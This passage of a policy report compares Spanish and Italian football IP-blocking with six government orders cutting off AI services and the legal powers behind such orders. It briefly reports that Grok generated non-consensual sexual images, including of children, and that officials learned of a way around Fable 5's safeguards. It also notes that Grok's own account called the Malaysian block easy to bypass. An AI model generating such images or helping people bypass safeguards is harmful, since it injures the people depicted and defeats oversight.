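The disruption lasted throughout the next day, well after AGCOM's platform had lifted the block. Resolvers and devices store recent DNS answers to avoid repeating lookups, and they kept using the false answer until their copies expired. Anyone who orders an emergency DNS block against a pirate or an AI service should expect a similar delay in restoring access.

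### Spain: half a million domains

Volunteers run OONI's testing app on their own internet connections. The app tries to open a list of websites and records whether each connection succeeds. OONI compared the results from Spain between 1 January and 1 June 2026 with results of the same tests from a machine in Frankfurt.

It counted an address as blocked on a Spanish network when at least two attempts took place within the same hour and more than 90% failed. The address also had to be working normally from Frankfurt, with more than five attempts and a failure rate below 1%. On one provider, Digi, OONI could use a clearer sign. Digi's network answered in place of the blocked website and presented a false security certificate, so one test was enough to prove interference. (Security specialists call this a man-in-the-middle attack, and OONI criticised it on privacy grounds.)

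To find which websites used blocked addresses, OONI looked up 9.2 million domain names four times a day. In total it found 7,441 blocked addresses and 554,507 affected domains. OONI gives the share of domains affected as 5.8%, although 554,507 out of 9.2 million is 6.0%. Its percentage would fit a list of about 9.56 million names, so either the list was longer than OONI states or there is a small error, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

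Cloudflare accounted for 501,305 of the domains, or 90%, on 2,218 addresses. That averages about 226 domains per address, but most domains appear to be concentrated on far fewer addresses. Digi's false certificates revealed 7,334 of the 7,441 blocked addresses, and OONI found only 10,759 domains on those. If OONI counted domains the same way throughout, the remaining 107 addresses had about 98% of the total, or roughly 5,000 domains each. One address belonging to the website builder Squarespace had 18,592. Amazon's main network had 4,286 blocked addresses, with fewer than three domains on each.

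On several networks, blocking 4 to 20 addresses in one hour affected over 400,000 domains, or roughly 20,000 to 100,000 per address. Blocking on Telefónica's network affected more than 400,000 domains in 144 separate hours. The worst hour reached 478,052, which is 86% of the total for the five months, so most of the same websites must have been blocked match after match.

OONI describes its total as an underestimate, because its volunteers test only certain websites and an address that none of those sites uses will not show up. According to OONI, LaLiga's president has talked of blocking around 3,000 addresses every weekend. Some of the errors could go the other way:

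- OONI began its domain lookups on 4 May, so for January to April it had to assume that each website was already at the address it used in May.
- The total includes domains that had some unblocked addresses, which people may still have been able to reach. These were a minority on the networks where OONI separated them out.
- The total also includes real pirate sites, such as rojadirectatv.global. News reports that LaLiga had blocked 500,000 lawful websites therefore went slightly too far, although pirates can hardly make up much of a group that size.

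Cloudflare paid for part of this research and has an interest in the result. In October 2025, Cloudflare complained to the US government about Spain's "overbroad court orders", according to TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard*. OONI did the work independently and published its data, including the list of blocked addresses, so LaLiga could check any of them against its own records.

### Domains are not visitors

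OONI calls its 9.2 million names the internet's most popular domains, which overstates their popularity. The list combines three rankings of a million sites each, a set of sites that researchers test for censorship, and names from certificate logs. About two thirds of the names probably come from the logs, which record any website with a certificate, however obscure. Many of those sites may not get a single Spanish visitor during a match.

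Other domains matter much more than a count suggests. The blocks hit several addresses for Amazon's S3 storage service, where other companies' apps and websites keep their files, and the registry from which programmers' tools download Terraform components. When one of these names fails, software that depends on it can fail as well, and the user has no idea why. The list of affected sites also includes:

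- Amnesty International's sites in Ireland and Australia, and UNICEF's in Italy and Greece
- the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo
- Australia's register for people who want to bar themselves from gambling
- Goodreads and Linux Mint.

Blocking the Australian Senate's website during a match between Elche and Alavés probably affected few people in Spain, but a site owner whose customers are Spanish can lose much of the weekend's business. Insider Sport (2026) reported that Carles Enric's site had become unreachable during matches. LaLiga told Enric that the site's address violated its intellectual property rights and suggested contacting Cloudflare. Enric also complained to Vodafone and published its reply on 25 February 2026. The company wrote that nothing in the ruling required it to prevent "collateral damage" or to tell users the real reason for a block, and that the court had authorised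 the blocking until 2027. Insider Sport also reported that the blocks had hit Freedom.gov, a US government site meant to help Europeans get around content bans.

Together, OONI's measurements and complaints like Enric's make it fairly clear that the damage is widespread and that for some people it is serious. The complaints can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, since people whose sites work do not complain, and OONI's measurements don't cover how much each owner lost. Nobody has put a credible figure in euros on the damage.

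### Why Spain's short blocks hit more sites than Italy's long ones

| | Italy (Sommese and colleagues) | Spain (OONI) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February 2024 to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
| Blocked addresses | 10,918 | 7,441 |
| Names searched | 262 million domains and 1.8 billion hostnames | 9.2 million domains |
| Names affected | 7,114 at the end, 7,742 earlier | 554,507 |
| Confirmed as unrelated to streaming | 510 at the end, 665 earlier | Not counted |
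| Usual length of a block | Months | Around match times |

Spain's blocks mostly end with the match. OONI tracked one Cloudflare address on seven Spanish networks through the season and saw the blocks start shortly before kick-off and finish soon after the final whistle. There may be exceptions. Bustos reported on Thursday 22 October 2026 that Olivier Maras, the consultant in Pego, had been without access to his company for 115 hours. If those hours were continuous, they began around Saturday lunchtime, so his block may have started with the weekend's football and not been lifted. He may also have been adding up several weekends.

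OONI's 554,507 domains in Spain should not be compared with the 510 Italian websites, because somebody opened and checked those sites and OONI did no such check. The closest Italian equivalent is the 14,856 hostnames in the two groups together. Spain's total is about 37 times as high, even though it comes from fewer blocked addresses, a shorter period and a much shorter list of names to search. Even if nine tenths of OONI's domains were dead, pirate or of no interest to anyone in Spain, the remaining 55,000 or so would be more than three times the undiscounted Italian figure.

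Most of the gap probably comes from which addresses are blocked. Most of the addresses Italy blocked belong to fifteen hosting companies, and Cloudflare is not one of them. When Italy did block one Cloudflare address, it cut off 40,000 websites. Italy's authorities keep blocks in place for months, but usually on addresses that few sites share, while LaLiga's lists regularly include addresses shared by tens of thousands of sites.

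The harm from a block also depends on how long it lasts. On Telefónica's network, the big blocks ran for at least 144 of the roughly 3,600 hours in OONI's study, or about 4% of the time. Permanent blocks on the same addresses could have done up to 25 times as much harm. The Italian system is also far worse for an individual owner, because 320 days is more than fifty times as long as 144 hours.

Multiplying the number of sites by the hours each was blocked gives a rough total for each country. In Spain, at least 400,000 domains were blocked for 144 hours over five months on one provider's network, or at least 57.6 million domain-hours. Italy's 510 confirmed sites, at 320 days each, come to about 3.9 million. Including all 7,114 affected hostnames, most of which never returned a web page, raises Italy's total to about 55 million over sixteen months. So even on the assumptions most favorable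 to LaLiga, the time limit in Spain did not make up for the choice of targets.

### The evidence that overblocking is rare

By contrast, the Premier League twice told the High Court in London that nobody had found any overblocking. That may well have been right, because the order covered servers used almost entirely for piracy, a rule the Spanish lists do not follow. The outside expert in Canada found no genuine complaints either.

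However, the league was checking its own blocks, and the Canadian expert relied heavily on the blocking contractor's data about lawful uses. The Twente researchers took Italy's full list of blocked addresses and looked for unrelated websites on them. Nobody seems to have done this in Britain, where the list is confidential. An outsider could still run a test like OONI's there, since it needs only volunteers with the app. If that test found no lawful sites blocked, it would be much better evidence than the league's own check.

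The European Commission concluded that reported incidents of wrongful blocking are very limited, but it relied on sources that were unlikely to know about them. Seventeen rights holders sent data for 2024 and eighteen for the first half of 2025, while almost no intermediaries did. Two national authorities reported such cases. Site owners rarely learn why their sites failed, so few reports would be expected even if the problem were large. The Commission also published its assessment before OONI began collecting data for its study.

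LaLiga denies that its blocks are "broad or indiscriminate". In its *Official statement* (February 2025), issued after the first complaints, it attributed the trouble to "a few IP addresses" and said it had proof of illegal content on them. This is compatible with OONI's results, since blocking a few addresses was enough to cut off lawful sites. LaLiga did not deny that lawful businesses had lost access, but accused Cloudflare of using them as a shield for pirates without their knowledge. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether lawful sites go down than about how many do and who is responsible.

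The Barcelona court found in March 2025 that the challengers had not proved or quantified any damage. But according to the Spanish Government's *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2025), a written answer to a member of Congress, Cloudflare and RootedCON had attached several reports about the harm to them and about other websites that people could not open. Perhaps those reports described the problem without quantifying it. The judge could not have seen OONI's figures, which cover 2026. The government declined to take a position and left the court to decide whether the blocks followed its judgment.

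### Could LaLiga leave shared addresses alone?

According to OONI's summary, a 2023 EUIPO discussion paper recommended that IP blocks last no longer than the event and exclude address ranges known to serve shared hosting. Spain has largely adopted the time limit but not the exclusion.

Excluding all of Cloudflare's addresses from blocking would greatly weaken LaLiga's efforts against piracy. LaLiga estimates that Cloudflare's network shields more than half of the addresses that illegally distribute its matches, and it puts the losses from piracy at €600–700 million a year. The exclusion would also give other pirates a strong reason to move to Cloudflare.

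Blocking by domain name would spare lawful sites that share an IP address with a pirate site, but it does little against boxes and apps that connect directly to an address. In December 2026, ADSLZone's *La piratería no entiende de fronteras y nuestra respuesta tampoco* (2026) reported that LaLiga was boasting of the blocking of another 2,715 pirate domains, while its address blocks in Spain still affected pages unrelated to football.

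Cloudflare can distinguish between customers that share an address because visitors' browsers send it the name of the requested site. It could cut off one pirate and leave everyone else online, without any internet provider blocking anything. LaLiga says that it asked for this kind of cooperation several times before the blocks began and that Cloudflare refused. Cloudflare says it complies with lawful requests. A court order requiring Cloudflare to disconnect a named customer would test both claims and put far fewer lawful websites at risk than blocking the address.

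## What happened when governments cut off AI services?

Governments have cut people off from AI services at least six times since 2023, each time without a judge's prior approval. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, three Southeast Asian countries blocked the chatbot Grok, and the US Commerce Department stopped two models made by the American company Anthropic. Only the Grok blocks cut off access on the network, much like the blocks that football leagues use. The other orders went to the AI companies. Microsoft obtained a court order against people who were misusing its AI systems.

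### Italy, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, did not properly inform the people whose data it collected and did not check whether users were children.

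The order rested on Article 58 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets a national authority temporarily ban a company's use of personal data. The Garante did not hear from OpenAI first, but it published the order and its reasons the next day. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy within about a day. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April after making several of them.

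Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered while ChatGPT was still unavailable. Interest in tools for getting around internet restrictions rose over the same period, so some programmers had probably regained access.

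The Garante's second order had less effect. On 28 January 2025 it asked the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately, and again published its reasons. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could reportedly keep using it.

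The Garante used the same power both times. OpenAI obeyed because it had a business in Europe to protect, but DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it. An order to the operator is fast and precise if the operator cooperates. Otherwise, the regulator is in much the same position as a sports league when a pirate's host ignores its takedown notice.

### Three countries block Grok

Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and is available inside his social network X. In early January 2026 it was producing sexualised images of real women and children without their consent, as Ng and Tarigan reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). Regulators in the EU and Britain opened or widened inquiries, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the service.

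Indonesia acted first, with its communications ministry announcing an investigation on 7 January and suspending access to Grok on 10 January. The legal basis was a 2020 ministerial regulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). Article 9 of that regulation requires online services to ensure their systems do not contain or spread prohibited material.

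The ministry had plenty of practice blocking online content, and Indonesia needed no new law or equipment to stop an AI service. The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026) reports that the ministry blocked about 2.7 million items during 2025, three quarters of them related to gambling.

Malaysia gave more warning before it restricted Grok. Its communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January under section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which deals with offensive online content. The companies answered on 7 and 9 January. Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026) records that the regulator found the answers inadequate because they relied mostly on users to report abuse. The regulator restricted access on 11 January as an interim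 measure.

The Philippine technology ministry ordered a block on Grok on 16 January, citing laws against child sexual abuse material and cybercrime. The telecoms regulator passed the order to internet providers (Delumen, *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*, 2026). The block took effect nationwide within 24 hours, according to BitPinas' *CICC to Lift Ban on Grok AI* (2026).

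All three governments gave their reasons in public statements and acted without a judge. Malaysia's regulator appointed solicitors to begin "legal proceedings" but did not explain what these would be. The blocks applied to everyone in each country and to everything Grok does, so someone who used it to translate letters lost access along with the people making the images.

A few days after Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, The Guardian reported that people there could still reach it. Grok's account on X described the Malaysian restriction as a DNS block that was easy to avoid. X remained available, so users whose internet providers refused to look up Grok's website could still get replies from Grok there. Nobody seems to have counted how many people got through, but the report suggests that the blocks were much less complete than the governments' announcements implied.

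Governments lifted their blocks on Grok after receiving promises of safety fixes. The Philippines did so on 21 January, after five days. Its cybercrime agency said in Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) that the platform would no longer use "any content manipulation". X's public commitment was narrower, covering only the editing of pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The agency's deputy director said officials had checked the new safeguards and were satisfied, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).

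Malaysia restored access on 23 January, two days after meeting the companies, but did not specify which measures had persuaded it. Indonesia restored access around 1 February. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) quotes a ministry official who called X's written commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process".

It is hard to tell how much the blocks contributed to these changes. Grok had limited its image tools to paying users before Indonesia acted, and X announced its worldwide restriction on editing shortly before the Philippine block, while facing a possible fine in Britain. The blocks added to the pressure on X, but the changes might have come without them.

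### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems against attack.

Three days later, on Friday at 1:15 p.m., US officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) reports that the company asked for more information about the concern. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence to supply either model to any other country or any foreign national and threatening criminal and civil penalties.

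The government said it acted because foreign military intelligence services, including those of China and Russia, might exploit the models. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown, and Americans could still legally use both models. But the requirement took effect at once and applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening but kept its older models online.

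It was also unclear who counted as foreign. A New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer described the restrictions as covering green card holders, who are lawful permanent residents, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the definition in the regulations excludes them. The letter was unpublished, so at first nobody outside the government and the company could check.

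That secrecy is routine for this kind of document. Commerce officials can write privately to a company to say it needs a licence for something, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. They have done this fairly often to stop sales of chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). None of the earlier letters applied to every foreigner in the world.

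The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, mentions a risk of military use but doesn't identify the use or the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the company had received only verbal evidence, and only of a minor weakness. Anthropic later reported that several older and weaker models could do everything the finding had shown Fable 5 doing. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but some US officials also told The New York Times that the document that had alarmed the government was misleading and that OpenAI's best model had the same abilities.

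### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

Export controls were written for goods, designs and software that leave the country. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back, but the model never moves. Most lawyers who have examined the letter doubt that this is an export.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department told companies that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. Those opinions were still on the department's website in June. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had this power.

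Commerce could reply that access to a model is almost as good as possession, because a foreign competitor can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about Chinese laboratories doing this, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the reply weak. Programmers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on foreigners inside the United States cover only the source code. If that risk doesn't make sharing the finished program a controlled release, it is difficult to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

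The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in listed countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to every country, so even civilians in Canada needed a licence.

The other legal basis was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used this power before. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the consultation process that the section requires. In the letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what criteria he would use to lift the restriction and who would decide.

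Rozenshtein, a law professor, gave the most favourable early reading in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), calling the legal framework at least superficially plausible. He argued that the numbers that make up a model are clearly technology, although controlling those would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. He also suggested that a model's answers might count as technology if they helped someone build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. A total ban would then depend on showing that Anthropic's filters did not work. He wrote on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter restricted the models and not particular answers, which makes his second argument harder for the government to use.

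The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Access returned eight days later, the company dropped the case, and no judge ever ruled on whether the letter was lawful. One of the company's lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that any business built on American AI still faced the same threat.

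### Was the order political?

Anthropic had been fighting the Trump administration for months. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The day after the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events were proving the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

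Some people therefore suspected that the security concern was a pretext. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI policy, called the administration's treatment of Anthropic "the antithesis of the rule of law", according to The National (2026). Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, said it was wrong to link the order to the Pentagon dispute. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem and Amodei had refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). People close to Anthropic told reporters that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call had included no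 details it could respond to.

Some evidence supports the government's side. Parts of the administration were trying to repair relations at the time, and officials were pressing ahead with a contract between Anthropic and the National Security Agency. Anthropic was also not the only company under pressure, since on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. But the government made that request before OpenAI's launch, whereas Anthropic received a legal threat after it had already launched.

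Courts have since disagreed about the separate Pentagon dispute. In August a federal court in California found that one government measure was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel measure, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Neither ruling settles why Lutnick sent his letter, and he may have acted for the reason he gave. But the department had published no test for deciding which models are dangerous, so it could not easily show that it would have treated another company's model the same way.

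### Getting the models back

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to exempt listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to Bove in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

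Fable 5 stayed off, so for several days only the version with fewer safeguards was available. That makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who was using the model, since it had chosen the organisations on the list but could not vet the general public.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the letter. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interfered more often with ordinary programming. In return for the department's decision, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It also promised the government earlier access to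 future models.

These commitments may be sensible, and Anthropic had supported government testing for some time. But it made them while its lawyers were preparing a stock market listing and the department was keeping the company's best products off the market. A company in that position would probably agree to much more than a court would order.

### Microsoft goes to court instead

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used its AI service without permission and helped others produce harmful content with it. Microsoft sued under existing laws, including those on computer fraud, copyright and organised crime. Before the defendants knew about the case, the court issued an order that let Microsoft take over a website central to their operation. The court unsealed the case in January 2025, after Microsoft had taken control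 of the website.

The order cut off the people behind the misuse but not Microsoft's paying customers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the people it accused, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company had traced them partly with information from the seized site.

Microsoft had advantages that a government may lack. It ran the AI service, so it could see the misuse in its own records and close the accounts without anyone's permission. It needed the court only for the part of the operation that belonged to somebody else. Microsoft noticed the misuse in late July 2024 and sued almost five months later. That is a reasonable time to build a case, but it does not show how fast a judge could act in an emergency.

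### Fast to stop, slow to restart

| Order | Warning beforehand | Who cut off access | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | None | OpenAI | Four weeks | Changes the regulator had listed |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Two days | Nobody completely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Grok, Indonesia | Three days | The state, through a national block | Three weeks | A written commitment |
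| Grok, Malaysia | Eight days | The state, through a national block | 12 days | A meeting and unspecified measures |
| Grok, Philippines | Little or none | Internet providers | Five days | Promised changes and an official check |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States | Four hours | Anthropic | 19 days for Fable 5, less for some users of Mythos 5 | A new filter and commitments to the government |

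Once an authority decided to stop a service, doing so took about a day or less in every case except DeepSeek's. Malaysia spent eight days exchanging letters with the companies before deciding, and had a written record of why it found their answers inadequate. The United States decided in an afternoon, then spent more than two weeks working out with Anthropic how serious the problem was.

Unlike live blocking orders, these AI orders had no expiry date. Each lasted until the authority that made it was satisfied, and the company had to work out what that required. The Garante handled this best. Twelve days after its 2023 order, it published a list of the changes OpenAI had to make. Anthropic's customers had no such list, and the members of Congress who asked for the criteria wanted roughly what the Garante had given OpenAI.

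The orders also stopped far more than the harm, though this was least true of ChatGPT, because the Garante objected to how OpenAI handled data in general. Grok's harm came from its image tools, but three countries blocked the whole chatbot. xAI could have switched off image editing and left the rest running, which is more or less what the regulators accepted in the end. An internet provider can't do that, because it can see that a user is connecting to Grok but not what they are asking for. Anthropic had far more control over its own service than any internet provider, and it still couldn't separate foreigners from Americans in an afternoon. If a company has not already built the means to carry out a narrow order, it may have to shut off the service for everyone.

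As far as the public accounts show, no court reviewed any of the six government orders while it was blocking access to the service. By contrast, a judge approved the English football orders before the blocks began. Football blocks also recur, so a case about them still matters after any one match. Legion's complaint was about a single order, and once that order ended, the company had little reason to pay for a ruling.

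## Which laws allow a fast stop to an AI service, and with what review?

Italy stopped ChatGPT with data protection law, and the United States stopped two Anthropic models with an export-control letter. Both acted within about a day, using laws that weren't designed for AI emergencies. The laws that do deal with AI or harmful online services are mostly slower. The best mix of speed and review is probably the American temporary restraining order, an ordinary court order that a judge can issue without hearing the other side but that expires after two weeks.

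These are the main powers in force in December 2026:

| Power | Threshold | Who decides | Notice to the company | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, unsafe AI systems | Breach of the Act and a risk to health, safety or rights | National regulator | Ten working days to reply, or none if urgent | No fixed end | National courts |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | The same | No fixed end | EU General Court |
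| Digital Services Act, interim measures | Apparent breach and urgent risk of serious damage to users | European Commission | No fixed period | A set period, renewable | EU General Court |
| Digital Services Act, access restriction | Continuing breach, serious harm and a crime threatening life or safety | National court | At least two weeks | Four weeks, extendable | National appeal courts |
| UK Online Safety Act, interim orders | Likely breach, with harm too serious to wait | Court, at Ofcom's request | None, if Ofcom justifies it | Until a set date or the final ruling | Appeal courts |
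| US temporary restraining order | Immediate and irreparable harm | Federal judge | None, if the applicant justifies it | 14 days, usually extendable once | Request to lift it on two days' notice |
| US emergency economic powers | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | President | None | One year, renewable | Federal courts |

### The EU's AI Act

National regulators deal with AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. A regulator that suspects a system is dangerous must first evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the regulator tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the regulator can ban the system from the national market. The ban stands unless another EU country or the Commission objects within three months, or within 30 days if the case involves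 a practice the Act prohibits outright.

The EU took this procedure from product safety law. Three weeks is a long time for a chatbot to keep doing harm, although a regulator could set a one-day deadline. Finding a breach may be harder than meeting the deadline, because most of the Act's detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. An amending law of summer 2026, the Digital Omnibus, also postponed those duties until December 2027 or later. For now, an ordinary chatbot could do a lot of harm without breaking many of the Act's rules. The EU closed one gap in the first week of December 2026, when a ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, as Vergnolle (2026) noted in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

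National regulators also have a blocking power under a 2019 regulation on product safety checks, which covers AI systems. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else will remove the risk, they can ask for content to be removed or for a warning to be shown to users. If that fails, they can require online intermediaries to restrict access to the website. This last-resort power is the closest the AI Act comes to a football block.

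The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the large models that many applications run on, took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *Article 93* in the Commission's online edition of the Act, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are formally requests, a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

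The Commission's AI Office, which handles these cases, can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission acts. Article 94 of the *EU AI Act* gives model providers the same procedural rights as sellers of ordinary products. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In urgent cases it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

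That urgent procedure is quite well designed for an emergency, and the Commission does not seem to have used it yet. One weakness is that the Commission investigates the provider, makes the decision and carries out the prompt review itself. The first independent check comes from the EU's General Court, where a case can take years, though the provider can ask the court to suspend the measure in the meantime. Another weakness is that Article 93 does not make restrictions expire.

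### The Digital Services Act

Article 70 of the Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets the Commission order interim measures against platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission must have an open investigation and find an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The order must run for a set period, which the Commission can renew. A platform that disobeys risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

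National regulators must follow a separate, step-by-step procedure to cut off a whole service. According to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the regulator first makes the company's management submit a plan to end the breach. It can ask a court to restrict access only if the breach continues, causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Before going to court, it must also give interested parties at least two weeks to comment. The Commission can start the same process against a very large platform, but only after exhausting its own powers and allowing 14 working days for comments.

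The company, the intermediaries that would carry out the block and any third party with a legitimate interest can all take part in the court proceedings, according to Prighter's *Article 51*. The website owners cut off by the Spanish football blocks were not offered this chance. An Article 51 restriction lasts four weeks, and the judge decides how many times the regulator may extend it.

X's European company is in Dublin, so Irish procedure matters most for the Grok case. Under Ireland's *Digital Services Act 2024* (2024), as consolidated by the Law Reform Commission, the Irish media regulator can seek a blocking order after a company has ignored a notice to end a breach. The breach must be continuing, the regulator must have exhausted its other powers, and the harm must be serious and impossible to avoid by other means.

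These conditions suit a platform that has defied regulators for months. They would be nearly useless against an AI agent that starts making fraudulent transfers on a Saturday night, because it threatens money rather than lives and the emergency would be over before the two-week comment period ended.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can ask a court for two kinds of order under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. A service restriction order makes companies such as payment firms and advertisers stop providing services to a website or app. An access restriction order makes internet providers or app stores impede access to it. Ofcom can seek an access restriction order only if a service restriction order has failed, or would probably fail, to prevent significant harm.

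The full orders usually come after Ofcom has established a breach. For an interim order, it is enough that the company is likely to be breaking its duties and that the harm is too serious for Ofcom to wait until it has proved the breach. Ofcom can apply without telling the company if it explains why. An interim order ends on the date the court sets or when the court rules on the full order, whichever is earlier. Ofcom can also require internet providers to tell people who try to open the service why they cannot.

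On paper, this is the best emergency power in the EU or Britain, because a judge decides, there is no minimum notice period and the order has an end date. But the Act defines harm as physical or psychological, so a fraud that only costs people money would be a weak case for a block.

Many chatbots are also outside the Act. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if its users cannot share content with each other, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, the rules may not apply to everything it generates. The Act could therefore cover one chatbot but not another that gives the same dangerous advice, because only the first searches the web.

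The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to fix this. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* says that the power covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate the Act's "priority" offences. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use it. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom and are asking only how to close the gap.

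The government's consultation on gaps in AI chatbot law covers tools that act on a user's behalf, according to the culture department's statement *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (DCMS, 2026). It could therefore bring some AI agents under Ofcom. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the gap will remain until regulations follow later that year.

Under consumer law, a court can also make an interim order against a website or app without notice when it thinks an infringement should stop immediately (Better Regulation, *Interim online interface orders*, 2024). The order would need a breach of consumer protection law, so it might apply to an AI service that misleads its customers but probably not to one that helps people write malware.

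### What the regulators did about Grok

Vergnolle cites an estimate from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok produced at least 23,000 child abuse images on X in late 2025 and early 2026. Both Ofcom and the European Commission had powers that could restrict access to X.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later X said that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept the case open. It sent legally binding requests for information. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it also planned an audit in February and March in which its researchers would use Grok through test accounts.

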